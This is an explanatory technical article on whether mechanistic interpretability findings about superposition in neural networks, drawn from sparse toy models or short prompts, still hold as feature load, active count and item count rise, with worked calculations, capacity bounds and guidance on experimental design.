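# Do interpretability findings from sparse or low-load settings hold under realistic loads?

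## What load means and why a mechanism can depend on it

Mechanistic interpretability researchers examine a trained neural network's weights and internal activations to explain how it produces its outputs. They want to find a mechanism, which is an account of how the weights turn inputs into outputs, specific enough to predict what the network does. They usually look where mechanisms are easiest to find, either in a tiny network trained on artificial data or in a large language model given a short prompt with two or three things to keep track of. In both cases, little competes for the same neurons. A language model in ordinary use has to represent far more at once, so a mechanism that holds in the easy case may not hold there. Whether it does is a question about load, a term that covers at least three different quantities.

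### Features, superposition, interference and readout

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this sentence mentions a dog". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, treat features as directions in activation space, the space with one axis for each dimension of a layer. Write F for the number of features and d for the number of dimensions. Feature i has a direction wᵢ and a value xᵢ, which is zero when the feature is absent. The layer's activation is then a weighted sum:

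h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + x_F w_F

A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, so if the number of features F exceeds d, some of the directions representing them must overlap. Representing features this way is called superposition. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, also require that some decoder can recover each feature's value to within a stated tolerance. Otherwise, even a network that compressed its inputs beyond recovery would count as using superposition.

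A neuron can respond to several unrelated features without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two perpendicular feature directions, one along each neuron. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, but the directions stay perpendicular and no information is lost.

The readout is the rule that recovers a feature's value from the activations. In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues it has three steps: project h onto the feature's direction, add a bias bᵢ, and apply a ReLU, the function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Written out, the readout of feature i is

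ReLU( |wᵢ|² xᵢ + Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ ), with the sum running over all other features j.

The term in xᵢ is the signal. The sum is the interference, the error that active features cause in the readout of other features because their directions overlap. Each term in the sum is the product of an overlap, which is fixed after training, and a value xⱼ, which changes with the input. An overlap with an absent feature adds no interference. The ReLU removes negative interference on absent features, and a negative bias can remove small positive interference too, though it also shrinks the signal.

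Papers use "interference" in different senses. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) uses it to mean the overlap between features and treats only positive overlap as harmful. That sense suits a study of geometry, but the overlap is the same whether one feature is active or fifty.

### Three kinds of load

Feature load is the number of features, F, divided by the number of dimensions, d. Active count, k, is the number of features active on one input; if each feature is active with probability p, k averages pF. Item count, n, is the number of items that a language model has to keep apart in a prompt, such as pairs of a person and a food.

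Feature load and active count are easy to confuse, and they do different things. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, approximate the interference on one feature as random noise. When a network represents all F features and spreads their directions as evenly as possible, the variance of that noise is about

k × (mean square of an active feature's value) × (F − d) / (d(F − 1)).

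If d and k stay fixed in a wide layer while the feature load rises from 10 to 100, the last factor rises by only a tenth, from roughly 0.9/d to 0.99/d. Doubling k instead doubles the variance. An experiment with ten times as many features but the same number active at once may therefore be a much milder test than it seems. However, experimenters often hold p fixed rather than k, so every added feature also raises the active count. Having more absent features also creates more chances for a false report, even if the noise on each one barely changes.

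In toy models, which are small networks trained on synthetic data whose true features are known, an experimenter can set both the feature load and the active count. Elhage and colleagues mainly vary p, which changes the active count. Guo and colleagues vary the width d, which changes the feature load, and separately vary the average k. Prieto and colleagues take their features from real text. Each feature is one of the 10,000 most frequent words in a Wikipedia corpus, after removing common function words, and is marked present or absent in a chunk of 20 lines or paragraphs. They can choose the width, but the text determines how many words are active and which ones occur together.

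Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so experimenters cannot measure or set F and k directly. They can set the number of items, n, by changing the length of the prompt, as studies of how models keep track of items do. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), for instance, examines how a model retrieves an entity from a group in its prompt. The prevailing account is that the model uses a positional mechanism, which finds the group by its place in the order. This explains behaviour with two or three groups, but the evidence for it weakens when there are more. There is no fixed ratio between n and k, because one item can involve several features and a longer prompt also spreads its items over more token positions.

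### Five features in a plane

The smallest useful example has F = 5 and d = 2, a feature load of 2.5. Five directions of length 1 lie at 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees, forming a regular pentagon. The readout for each feature projects onto its direction, adds a bias of −0.309 and applies a ReLU. The bias is the negative of the overlap between neighbouring directions, which is the cosine of 72 degrees, or 0.309.

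Suppose only the feature at 0 degrees is active, with value 1. Its own projection is 1, its two neighbours each get 0.309, and the two far features get −0.809. The bias brings the neighbours down to zero and the ReLU removes the negative values, so the readout is 0.691 for the active feature and zero for the others. This identifies the correct feature but understates its value. By symmetry, the same holds for each of the five features.

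When the features at 0 and 144 degrees are both active, each gets 1 from itself and −0.809 from the other, for a total of 0.191. The inactive feature at 72 degrees lies between them and gets 0.309 from each, for a total of 0.618. The remaining two features each total −0.5. The bias then pushes both active features below zero, so the readout misses them and reports only the inactive feature at 72 degrees, with a value of 0.309.

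A better bias would not help, because the two active directions add up to an arrow of length 0.618 pointing at 72 degrees, the same arrow that the feature at 72 degrees produces alone at strength 0.618. If features can take any value between 0 and 1, these two inputs produce the same activation, and no readout can tell them apart. Shi and colleagues show a similar collision with three directions 120 degrees apart: when all three are equally active, they sum to zero, the same activation as an empty input. The pentagon is already an efficient arrangement, since by a standard lower bound no five unit directions in a plane have a smaller total squared overlap.

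Some pairs are read out correctly, though. When the features at 0 and 72 degrees are both active, each projects to 1.309, the bias subtracts 0.309, and both outputs are exactly 1, which is more accurate than the readout of either feature alone. Accuracy therefore depends on which features are active together as well as how many. Prieto and colleagues find networks that use such helpful interference on their word data, where "December" contributes to the reconstruction of "Christmas". They point out that most work on superposition has assumed sparse and uncorrelated features, and in that setting interference looks like pure noise.

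The table counts every combination of the five features at value 1. A combination passes if the readout is positive for every present feature and for no absent one.

| Active count k | Combinations | Combinations that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 (neighbours) |
| 3 | 10 | 5 (three in a row) |
| 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |

Real training produces something close to this idealised version. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) proves that a regular pentagon is a critical point of the loss (a place where the gradient is zero) when every input has exactly one active feature. Its pentagon has directions of length 1.170 and a bias of −0.282. With these values, the error when the features at 0 and 144 degrees are both present is worse than in the idealised version. Both still come out as zero,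 and the absent feature now comes out at 0.56.

Training can settle on weights that handle some inputs badly because sparse data rarely includes those inputs. With p = 0.05, about 77% of inputs have no active feature, 20% have one, and only 2.3% have two or more. Elhage and colleagues split the training loss by active count, and inputs with k of the F features active carry a weight of pᵏ(1 − p)^(F − k). When p is small, inputs with zero or one active feature dominate, so the weights that minimise the loss are mostly those that suit these inputs.

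With p = 0.5, two or more features are active on about 81% of inputs. If we weight the combinations in the table by how often they occur, the pentagon fails on about 1.1% of inputs at p = 0.05 and on exactly half of them at p = 0.5, even though its weights are identical in both cases. The average score of nearly 99% on sparse data was accurate but did not predict performance on denser data.

The effect also occurs outside pentagons. Shi and colleagues analyze two features that share a single dimension in opposite directions, each equal to 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A ReLU readout recovers a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is about 95% at p = 0.05 and zero at p = 0.5. The best purely linear readout recovers half at any p. A claim that a network "represents" both features is therefore incomplete without the readout and the activation probability.

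### Why research starts at low load

Researchers begin with sparse toy models mostly for practical reasons, even though the results are fragile. The experimenter generates a toy model's data and so knows what the features are, whereas Elhage and colleagues note that an ordinary network has no such ground truth. A toy model also has few enough weights to read one by one.

This makes toy models good test beds for interpretability methods. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) proposes a way to split a network's weights into separate mechanisms and tests it on the same toy model. The correct decomposition there is one weight column per feature, used only when that feature is active, so a wrong decomposition is easy to spot. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) calls the toy model a "model organism", by analogy with fruit flies and mice in biology.

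Elhage and colleagues thought superposition would probably carry over from their toy models to real networks, but they were much less sure about its geometry, including the pentagons.

### Three questions that get run together

"Does the mechanism hold at realistic load?" can mean three things, and the evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

A finding might hold under realistic loads in the sense that the same weights still work. We can test this by freezing the network and changing only its inputs. The pentagon fails this test at p = 0.5.

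Another question is whether training at the higher load produces the same mechanism. Answering it requires training a new network rather than changing the inputs to an existing one. When Elhage and colleagues trained their network on five features of unequal importance in two dimensions, the pentagon appeared at p = 0.1. At p = 0.2, the network instead stored the four most important features as two opposite pairs and left out the fifth. On dense data, it kept only the top two, at right angles, with no superposition. Their phase diagrams map such switches for even smaller networks. Even when Guo and colleagues made all 10,000 features in their version equally important and equally frequent, with 50 active on average, narrow networks barely represented some of them.

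Testing frozen weights at a different load and retraining the network at that load are separate tests, and neither can replace the other. Frozen weights can fail at a load where a retrained network works in a different way, and they can also keep working at a load where training would never have produced them.

A mechanism can work in theory under any load and still play no part in a given large language model. Finding the mechanism's output inside the model doesn't show that the model uses it. Shi and colleagues discuss a result by Hänni and colleagues that in suitable networks with random weights, a linear readout can recover the logical AND of every pair of features, which is true when both features are present. Those networks weren't trained to compute anything, so a successful readout on a trained model may also be recovering something the model never uses. To show that the model uses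 the mechanism, researchers have to change the internal quantity and check whether the output changes as it should if the model uses the mechanism.

A language model's weights are already fixed, so raising the item count tests whether a mechanism that the model uses on short prompts still operates on longer ones. Accuracy alone cannot settle this, because a model that still answers correctly with many items may be using either the original mechanism or a different one. For the second case, *Mixing Mechanisms* proposes two alternatives to the positional account. In one, the lexical mechanism, the model finds the right group by the entity named in the question, regardless of the group's position.

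## Calculating the load at which a mechanism should fail

If a mechanism is specific enough to predict a network's outputs, researchers can also use it to calculate the load at which those outputs should go wrong. They can do this before running any experiments and use the result to decide which ones are worth running. If the calculated load is 20 active features, a success with three active features is very weak evidence about a network that normally has 50.

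### Noise in a linear readout

Suppose a layer stores F features along random unit vectors in d dimensions, and k of the features are active, each with value 1. To read a feature, we project the activation onto its vector and count the feature as present if the result is above 1/2.

The interference on an absent feature is a sum of k overlaps. To find the size of one overlap, rotate the axes so that the first axis lies along the feature's direction. The overlap with another random direction is then simply that direction's first coordinate. The squares of its d coordinates add up to 1 and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/d. Positive and negative overlaps are equally likely, so the overlap itself averages zero. Adding k independent overlaps gives a variance of k/d, and therefore a typical error of

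√(k/d).

An absent feature should read 0 and a present one should read 1, so both are half a unit from the threshold of 0.5. For large d the error is approximately normal, and its tail gives the share of features that land on the wrong side of the threshold. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact distribution for directions with independent normal coordinates. Once the length of the activation vector is fixed, the readouts of absent features are independent normal variables with a standard deviation of √(k/d) times a factor close to 1.

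With d = 1,000 and F = 10,000, the averages per input are:

| Active count k | Noise √(k/d) | Absent features reported | Active features missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.003 | almost none |
| 20 | 0.14 | 2 | 0.003 |
| 30 | 0.17 | 19 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.22 | 130 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 560 | 6 |

At k = 10, the threshold is five standard deviations away, and a false report occurs about once in 350 inputs. False reports begin to outnumber true ones at around k = 35. At k = 100, the threshold is only 1.6 standard deviations away, and about 5.7% of the 9,900 absent features cross it, so about six in seven reported features are false. Changing the threshold doesn't fix the readout. At k = 100, a threshold of 0.9 reduces the false reports to about 22 but misses 38 of the 100 active features.

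The breaking point depends much less on the number of features, F, as the noise formula of Guo and colleagues implied. The readout averages one false report per input at about k = 18 with 10,000 features and about k = 11 with a million. By the same formula, spreading the 10,000 directions as evenly as possible reduces the noise by only about 5%.

### Typical inputs and worst inputs

The table averages over random sets of active features, but the same layer does far worse on a few particular sets. For example, an absent feature reads as fully present when the ten features whose directions overlap it most are active. Those ten overlaps have the same sign and are each about 0.1, compared with a typical 0.03, so they add up to about 1.06. Random sets of ten active features almost never cause an error, but five of these overlapping features are enough to pass the threshold.

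A guarantee for every input has to allow for overlaps that line up like this. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) ask how many dimensions a layer needs for one fixed linear map to recover every feature to within an error ε. The map must do this on every input with at most k active features whose values lie between −1 and 1. It is enough to keep every overlap below ε/k, because k of them then total less than ε even if they all have the same sign. Random directions achieve this once d reaches a constant times k² log F / ε².

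The paper's lower bound shows that no linear scheme can do much better. The F × F table of how strongly each feature's readout responds to each feature has diagonal entries close to 1 and rank at most d, the width. A theorem by Alon implies that when d is too small, every large enough subset of the features contains a pair with a large off-diagonal entry. Turán's theorem, a result about graphs without large cliques, then implies that there are so many of these interfering pairs that some feature has at least 2k others interfering with it by more than ε/k each. At least k of these interference terms share a sign, so activating the corresponding k features together produces an error above ε. To keep errors within ε, the width must therefore grow at least as fast as (k²/log k) × log(F/k).

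The proof requires F to exceed 5k³/ε². For ε = 1/2, that threshold is 20,000 features at k = 10 and 20 million at k = 100, so the proof does not cover the worked example with 10,000 features at either value of k.

A nonlinear decoder can work with far fewer dimensions. Basis pursuit, a standard method from compressed sensing, considers all the feature vectors that could have produced the activation and picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. With suitable feature directions, it exactly recovers every input with k active features at a width of about k log(F/k). But it solves a new optimisation problem for each input, which a single neural network layer cannot do.

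The next table shows the two growth rates for F = 10,000, using natural logarithms. It leaves out the constant factors, so only the growth down each column is meaningful.

| k | One linear map: k² log F | Sparse optimisation: k log(F/k) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 1 |
| 2 | 37 | 17 | 2 |
| 10 | 920 | 69 | 13 |
| 100 | 92,000 | 460 | 200 |

At k = 1 the two laws cannot be distinguished, since both widths grow only with the logarithm of F, as Shi and colleagues note. At k = 2 the widths differ by a factor of about two, which unknown constants could easily hide. An experiment with one or two active features therefore cannot show which law a network follows, and the laws make very different predictions for k = 100.

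Garg and colleagues extend the quadratic lower bound to features that are either present or absent and to readouts that only have to classify them. They conclude that adding a bias and an activation function, as the toy models in the previous section did with a ReLU, doesn't significantly raise the number of features a layer can store. This bound again applies to the worst input. On random inputs, the plain threshold readout above needed 1,000 dimensions for k = 10, whereas the random construction in the proof needs about 14,700 for ε = 1/2. That is more dimensions than there are features, so giving each feature its own dimension would take fewer.

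Measuring the overlaps among feature directions isn't enough to apply the bound to a given network. Garg and colleagues construct a code in which all the feature directions are nearly parallel, yet a linear map still reads every feature accurately. This is possible because each feature's direction only has to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' readout vectors, and a feature's readout vector can differ from its direction. If both kinds of vector have lengths close to 1, the feature directions can't all be nearly parallel.

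### From storing features to computing with them

A network also has to combine features, for example to detect that a text is in French and mentions a dog. The standard test problem is to compute the AND of every pair of features, which gives F(F − 1)/2 outputs.

Li and colleagues analyse a version in which the features are in superposition but each AND has its own neuron. The neuron adds the readouts of its two features, which gives 2, 1 or 0 plus noise, and fires if the sum is above a threshold. With the threshold at 3/2, random inputs, and log k small compared with log F, the expected number of wrong outputs goes to zero once d exceeds 16 k log F. Moving the threshold close to 2 lowers the required d to 4 k log F, because far more pairs have one active feature than two, so false positives are the main errors to prevent.

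If all outputs only need to be correct with probability approaching 1, the two figures halve, to 8 and 2 times k log F, because errors come in clusters. One badly read feature causes errors in many of its pairs at once, so a few rare draws can keep the average error count high even when nearly every draw has no errors.

All four thresholds describe random inputs, so they grow in proportion to k rather than k², apart from logarithms. The constants need care at k = 10 and F = 10,000, because log k is not small next to log F. The full formulas then give widths of about 1,840, 1,230, 1,660 and 1,150, so the eightfold spread shrinks to a factor of 1.6.

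With 10,000 features, this design needs 50 million output neurons. Computation in superposition uses fewer neurons than outputs, and *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows how random subsets make that possible. Let d now be the number of neurons in the computing layer, and suppose first that each input feature has its own line, without superposition.

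1. Connect each neuron to each feature with probability q and weight 1, and give every neuron a bias of −1. A neuron's output is then the number of active features it is connected to, minus one, or zero if there are none.
2. For a pair of features a and b, find the neurons connected to both. There are about dq² of them.
3. Read "a AND b" as the average output of those neurons.

If a and b are both active, each of these neurons outputs 1 plus the number of other active features it is connected to, so the average is about 1 + (k − 2)q. If only one of them is active, the average is about (k − 1)q. If neither is active, a neuron needs two other active features to output anything, so the error is even smaller. The readout works as long as kq is small.

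The proof sets q to (log F)²/√d. Each pair then shares about (log F)⁴ neurons, enough for the averages to be reliable for all pairs at once, and the error falls below ε when d is a constant times (log F)⁸/ε². The number of neurons therefore grows more slowly than any power of F, while the number of outputs grows as F². But the theorem holds k fixed while F goes to infinity, and its constants make it impractical. For a million features, (log₂ F)⁸ is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰. With ε = 1/2, the formula gives 10¹¹ neurons, compared with 5 × 10¹¹ for one neuron per AND.

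The mechanism can work with far fewer neurons than the proof requires. With a million features, q = 0.025 and d = 160,000, each pair of features shares about 100 neurons. When k = 4 features are active, the readout for a pair with one active member is about 0.075, well below the threshold of 1/2. If k rises to 21 with the same weights, that readout rises to 0.5, and the network gives false positives for about half of the 21 million pairs with exactly one active member. The network's behaviour at k = 2 gives no sign of this failure, but an experimenter can test the prediction.

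If the input features are themselves in superposition, each neuron picks up further interference through each of its connections to about qF features. Hänni and colleagues prove that a width of about √F, ignoring logarithmic factors, is enough for a single layer, though they give the larger figure of F^(2/3) in their abstract.

Even the small numbers in the random-subset construction exclude the separate set of weights needed to read each AND from the shared neurons. *Compressed Computation* (2025), which recasts the all-pairs problem as a toy model, points out that this readout makes the network effectively two layers deep. A stricter accounting requires the outputs to be in superposition too, so that the next layer can use them in that form. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, use a counting argument to prove bounds for that case.

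Suppose a network architecture must be able to compute any list of T pairwise ANDs, depending on how its weights are set. Different lists need different weights, and there are so many lists that the weights must hold at least about T log T bits. Layers with d neurons have d × d weight matrices, so with a constant number of bits per weight, d must be at least about √(T log T). Equivalently, d neurons can compute at most about d²/log d outputs. For d = 1,000, ignoring the constant, that is about 145,000 outputs, or 145 per neuron. The number of features a layer can store has no comparable limit, since it grows exponentially with d when k is fixed.

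The bound holds for any activation function, even at k = 2 and even if the network may make some errors. Adler and Shavit also give an explicit construction that nearly matches it when k is constant, using about √T log T neurons to compute all T outputs without error. For larger active counts, their construction multiplies the number of neurons by about k × 2ᵏ × log F. Leaving out the logarithm, that factor is 8 at k = 2, about 10,000 at k = 10, and about 10³² at k = 100. The number of neurons actually needed may grow much more slowly, because their lower bound does not rise with k. The two bounds are therefore too far apart at realistic active counts to determine the load at which a mechanism should fail.

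None of these proofs involves training. A lower bound still constrains trained networks, since no training procedure can fit more information into the weights than they can hold. A construction is much weaker evidence about trained networks, because it shows only that suitable weights exist, and gradient descent may never find them. Separate experiments have shown that some small trained networks do resemble Adler and Shavit's construction.

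### How errors build up over layers

A construction that works in one layer can still fail in a deep network, because each layer receives the errors of the one before. For a layer with random weights, Hänni and colleagues show that the output error is at most about √k times the input error, again up to logarithmic factors. If the error grew at that rate, an initial error of 0.05 with k = 10 would become 0.16 after one layer and reach the threshold of 0.5 after two.

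The number of active features can also rise with depth. Ten active features form 45 active pairs, and those 45 form 990 pairs. Hänni and colleagues therefore consider only circuits that keep the number of active features at or below k in every layer. Researchers who measure k at a network's input and assume it stays the same in later layers may badly underestimate the load.

Hänni and colleagues insert correction layers to stop the errors from growing. Because each feature can only be 0 or 1, a readout of 0.1 can be rounded to 0. For instance, the function ReLU(2x − 1/2) − ReLU(2x − 3/2) turns any value below 0.25 into 0 and any value above 0.75 into 1. If the error is already too large, the function increases it, so an absent feature that reads 0.6 comes out at 0.7. This simple version takes two neurons per feature. The construction in the paper shares neurons between features, so a layer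 of width d can correct up to about d^1.5 features. It reduces the interference by a large factor if the incoming interference is small enough.

A network that alternates AND layers with correction layers can compute a circuit with L layers of logic in 2L layers, at a width of about F^(2/3) × k², for all but a negligible fraction of the permitted inputs. Adler and Shavit avoid the build-up of error differently, with a construction that leaves no error to pass on.

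If trained networks correct errors in this way, they should fail abruptly as load rises. Each correction layer removes the accumulated errors as long as the load is below the rounding limit, but above it the errors grow from layer to layer. A test at moderate load would therefore find no warning signs. There is little evidence that real models do this. Hänni and colleagues cite experiments by Heimersheim and Mendel on GPT-2 small, an early language model, in which small changes to the activations barely affected the output, but they call this weak evidence for error correction. The argument also depends on features being binary. If a feature can take any value between 0 and 1, a readout of 0.1 may be its real value, which rounding would destroy.

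### Associative memory, where the threshold is sharp

Theory gives growth rates with unknown constants for most of the mechanisms above, except associative memories, which are networks that store patterns or facts and return them when cued. The classical example is the Hopfield network, which has d units and stores each pattern as a state that the units settle into. It can store about 0.14d patterns, so a network with 1,000 units holds about 140. Amit and colleagues derived this limit in 1985 using statistical physics.

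Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, study a task closer to what a language model does with facts. The network has to map each of P inputs, such as cities, to its own output, such as a country. Every input and output has a random vector with d coordinates, and all the facts share a single d × d weight matrix. The matrix gives each possible output a score, and a fact counts as stored if its correct output beats the other P − 1. The load is

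α = P log P / d².

This combination follows from a rough count. A matrix chosen without regard to the facts gets any one of them right with probability 1/P, and all of them with probability about P^(−P), which equals e^(−P log P). The matrix has d² numbers that can be adjusted to overcome those odds, so the limit should come when P log P is comparable to d². The exact threshold is α = 1/2, which Giorlandino and colleagues first derived for a simplified problem in which each input has its own set of competing outputs, and which Barnfield and colleagues proved for the original problem. For d = 1,000, the threshold is about 46,500 facts. This is far more than the Hopfield figure, partly because picking one output from a list takes far less information than restoring a whole pattern. The limits per weight are about 0.72 bits for facts and 0.14 bits for Hopfield patterns.

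The threshold also depends on how the matrix stores the facts. The traditional Hebbian rule, which multiplies each output vector by its input vector and adds up the results, fails at α = 1/8. If the scores are scaled so that wrong outputs' scores have a standard deviation of 1, the highest of P wrong scores is about √(2 log P). Correct scores average √(log P / α) under this rule, but they also have a standard deviation of 1, so the lowest of the P correct scores is about √(2 log P) below that average. For every fact to be recalled correctly, the average must therefore be at least 2√(2 log P), which requires α to be below 1/8. If the correct scores had no spread, the average would only need to reach √(2 log P), which it does up to α = 1/2.

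The optimal matrix essentially removes this spread. The theory predicts that, below capacity, the matrix places all the correct scores close to a single value, just high enough to exceed the scores of wrong outputs. Giorlandino and colleagues trained networks with d = 150 at loads of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.2, which correspond to about 690, 1,530 and 3,330 facts. At all three loads, the scores of wrong outputs followed the same normal distribution, and training had pushed the correct scores into its right-hand tail. The spread of the correct scores grew markedly as the load crossed capacity, and for many facts the correct output no longer had the highest score.

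In a large network at α = 0.1, both ways of storing facts recall everything, so a researcher can't tell from perfect accuracy which one the network uses. Between α = 1/8 and α = 1/2, only the method with the higher capacity still works, so the calculation gives the range of loads at which an accuracy test can distinguish the two.

The threshold also depends on the rank of the weight matrix, but less than proportionally. Passing the facts through a middle layer of width d/2 lowers the threshold from 0.50 to 0.46, and a width of d/4 lowers it to 0.31.

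Even these sharp values are limits for very large networks. Giorlandino and colleagues found that their trained networks stored more facts than the theory predicted, and they expect the gap to shrink only in proportion to 1/log P, up to factors that change more slowly. Increasing P from 1,500 facts to a million would roughly halve the gap. A small network that still recalls every fact slightly above α = 1/2 is therefore not evidence against the theory.

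## Varying the load in training and in testing

Most of the calculations so far give growth rates with unknown constants, so finding the load at which a particular network fails requires an experiment. The experimenter can either freeze a trained network and change its inputs, or train a new network at each load.

### Freezing the weights or retraining them

The two designs can give very different results for the same mechanism. The table shows this for the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, with F = 10,000 features, d = 1,000 dimensions and active values spread evenly between 0 and 2. It gives the squared error under each design as a percentage of the error of a network that always outputs zero. We calculated the errors by treating interference as normally distributed noise, as Guo and colleagues do.

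| Active count k | Trained at k = 50, then frozen | Retrained at this k |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16% | 16% |
| 100 | 41% | 30% |
| 200 | 112% | 51% |

At k = 200 the frozen network does worse than one that outputs nothing, and about three quarters of its error comes from absent features that it marks as present. Its readouts activate for any projection above about 0.6 (for directions of length 1). This threshold suits k = 50, where the interference has a standard deviation of 0.24, but at k = 200 the standard deviation is 0.49, so absent features often exceed it. Retraining raises the threshold to about 0.95, which blocks much of the interference but also more of the weakly active features. The retrained network otherwise works the same way. Its directions are spread as before, and it still uses a projection, a bias and a ReLU.

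A frozen test alone would therefore suggest that the mechanism breaks down by k = 200, but an experimenter who only retrained would miss that the original network is useless at that k. An experimenter can tell a badly set threshold from a real loss of information by keeping the directions and refitting only the readout. Guo and colleagues tried something close to this, keeping the directions random and training only one shared length and one shared bias. As the width changed, the error followed the same trend as in fully trained networks.

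In both designs, an experimenter who changes k should keep F, d, the distribution of active values and the relative importance of the features fixed. If the network is retrained, the optimiser, the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and the length of training should also stay fixed. Training length matters because a network that needs more steps at high load can look like one that has reached its capacity. Guo and colleagues trained for 30,000 steps and confirmed that 50,000 gave the same results. They also repeated several settings with ten random seeds and found almost no variation in the loss.

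Raw loss is hard to compare across loads because even a network that always outputs zero has a loss proportional to k. The table therefore divides by that network's loss. An average can also hide which features fail. A network could score 50% by recovering every feature poorly, or by recovering half of them perfectly and ignoring the rest. Plotting the error of each feature distinguishes these cases.

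Experimenters also need a measure of the mechanism itself, such as the number of features that have a direction or the number that share a dimension. They usually start with the table of overlaps between all pairs of directions. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) instead identifies the subspaces that groups of features share, since features interfere only within a shared subspace. Its description is meant to be independent of how the features are labelled, so two networks can match even if they group different features together.

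### From dedicated dimensions to shared ones

Elhage and colleagues retrained their toy model at each activation probability p. Their smallest case has two features and one dimension, so the model has three natural choices: store only the first feature, store only the second, or store both in opposite directions. Storing both works perfectly unless both features are active at once, in which case they partly cancel.

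We can calculate where the best choice changes. Suppose active values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the second feature's errors count I times as much as the first's, with I at most 1. Ignoring the second feature and always guessing its average costs I(p/3 − p²/4). Storing an opposed pair with no bias costs p²(1 + I)/6, because errors occur only when both features are active. The pair is better when

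p < 4I / (2 + 5I).

The boundary is p = 0.57 for equally important features and p = 0.16 when the second feature is a tenth as important. Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks at each point of a grid of importance and probability, discarded the worst and averaged the rest. The resulting phase diagram had sharp boundaries, as did their own calculation of the best weights. At a boundary, the losses of two different arrangements cross, so the best weights jump from one to the other.

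Larger networks also switched to sharing dimensions among features as inputs became sparser. In one sweep, the network had 20 features and five dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. On dense inputs, the top five features each got a dimension and the rest were not represented. As the inputs became sparser, opposed pairs of features appeared, at first only among the less important ones. On very sparse inputs, all the features shared dimensions, and negative biases removed positive interference. A network with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly.

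To see the arrangements more clearly, Elhage and colleagues made 400 features equally important and gave the network 30 dimensions. They defined the dimensionality of feature i as

Dᵢ = |wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ·wⱼ)²,

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature with its own dimension scores 1. Each member of an opposed pair scores 1/2, and each corner of a regular pentagon scores 2/5. Triangles give 2/3 and tetrahedra 3/4. The trained features clustered at these fractions instead of spreading smoothly between them, and opposed pairs dominated over a wide range of p.

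A mechanism found at one load is a good indication of how the model works at other loads within such a range, but it may not apply beyond the boundary, and the weights need not change gradually before that point. Unequal feature frequencies can also cause an abrupt change. When Elhage and colleagues made one of the five features in a pentagon rarer, the pentagon first deformed. Once that feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement became two pairs of opposed features, with the rarer feature left out.

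Training doesn't always find the best arrangement, because gradient descent has trouble moving between geometries. Elhage and colleagues therefore fitted their two-dimensional networks several times and kept the run with the lowest loss. This is reasonable for mapping the optimum, but someone who wants to know what training usually produces also needs the share of runs that end in each arrangement, since a single failed run at high load could be bad luck.

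### Partial and full representation

Polygons are easy to see in two dimensions, but wide networks with many active features need a statistical description. Guo and colleagues (September 2026) provide one for the same toy model, with F mostly at 10,000 and all features equally important. They count the represented features with

r = (Σ |wᵢ|²)² / Σ |wᵢ|⁴.

If 3,000 directions have the same length and the others have length zero, r is 3,000. In narrow networks, training gave some features directions of substantial length and others directions of almost zero length, even though the features were identical. Guo and colleagues call this partial representation. As the width increased, r rose continuously until every feature had a direction of similar length, which they call full representation. Even partial representation involves superposition, since r always exceeded d.

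The split comes from a trade-off. Ignoring a feature costs an error that doesn't depend on the width. Representing it reduces that error but exposes its readout to interference and adds interference to every other readout. For a share r/F of represented features, the approximate loss is

L = (r/F) L_rep + (1 − r/F) L_unrep.

When 1 ≪ k ≪ d ≪ F, the two costs per feature are roughly

L_unrep ≈ (k/F) × (mean square of an active value)

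L_rep ≈ 2 × (variance of an active value) × k² r log(F/k) / (F² d).

L_rep rises with r because more represented features mean more interference. The value of r that minimises the total reaches F at a critical width that grows as

d* ~ k log(F/k).

For values spread between 0 and 2, the constant in front is 1. With F = 10,000 and k = 50, the formula gives d* ≈ 265, while Guo and colleagues treat their trained networks as fully representing the features from a width of 350. The formula is less reliable about the effect of variance in the active values. It predicts that d* rises with this variance, but in the experiments d* fell as the variance increased. Solving the full approximation numerically reproduces the fall.

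The loss behaves differently in the two phases:

| | Well below d* | Well above d* |
|---|---|---|
| Represented features | only some | all |
| Growth of loss with k | proportional to k | roughly proportional to k² |
| Effect of a larger width | loss falls slowly | loss falls as 1/d |

If we hold the width fixed and raise k, the loss therefore grows quickly at first and then more slowly. The growth slows when the network no longer represents some features, but on a graph of total loss this might look like a network that handles high load well. We can tell the two apart by the lengths of the directions.

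A network can also represent every feature without allowing accurate readout. In the large-network formulas, a network at the critical width represents every feature but still has about half the error of a network that outputs zero. With d = 1,000 and F = 10,000, training should keep every feature up to about k = 280, but the plain threshold readout in the previous section gave mostly false reports from about k = 35. Both limits grow roughly as d divided by a logarithm, but the constants differ greatly because squared error only lightly penalizes many small mistakes that a detection test counts as failures. Finding a direction for every feature therefore doesn't show that later layers can use each one reliably.

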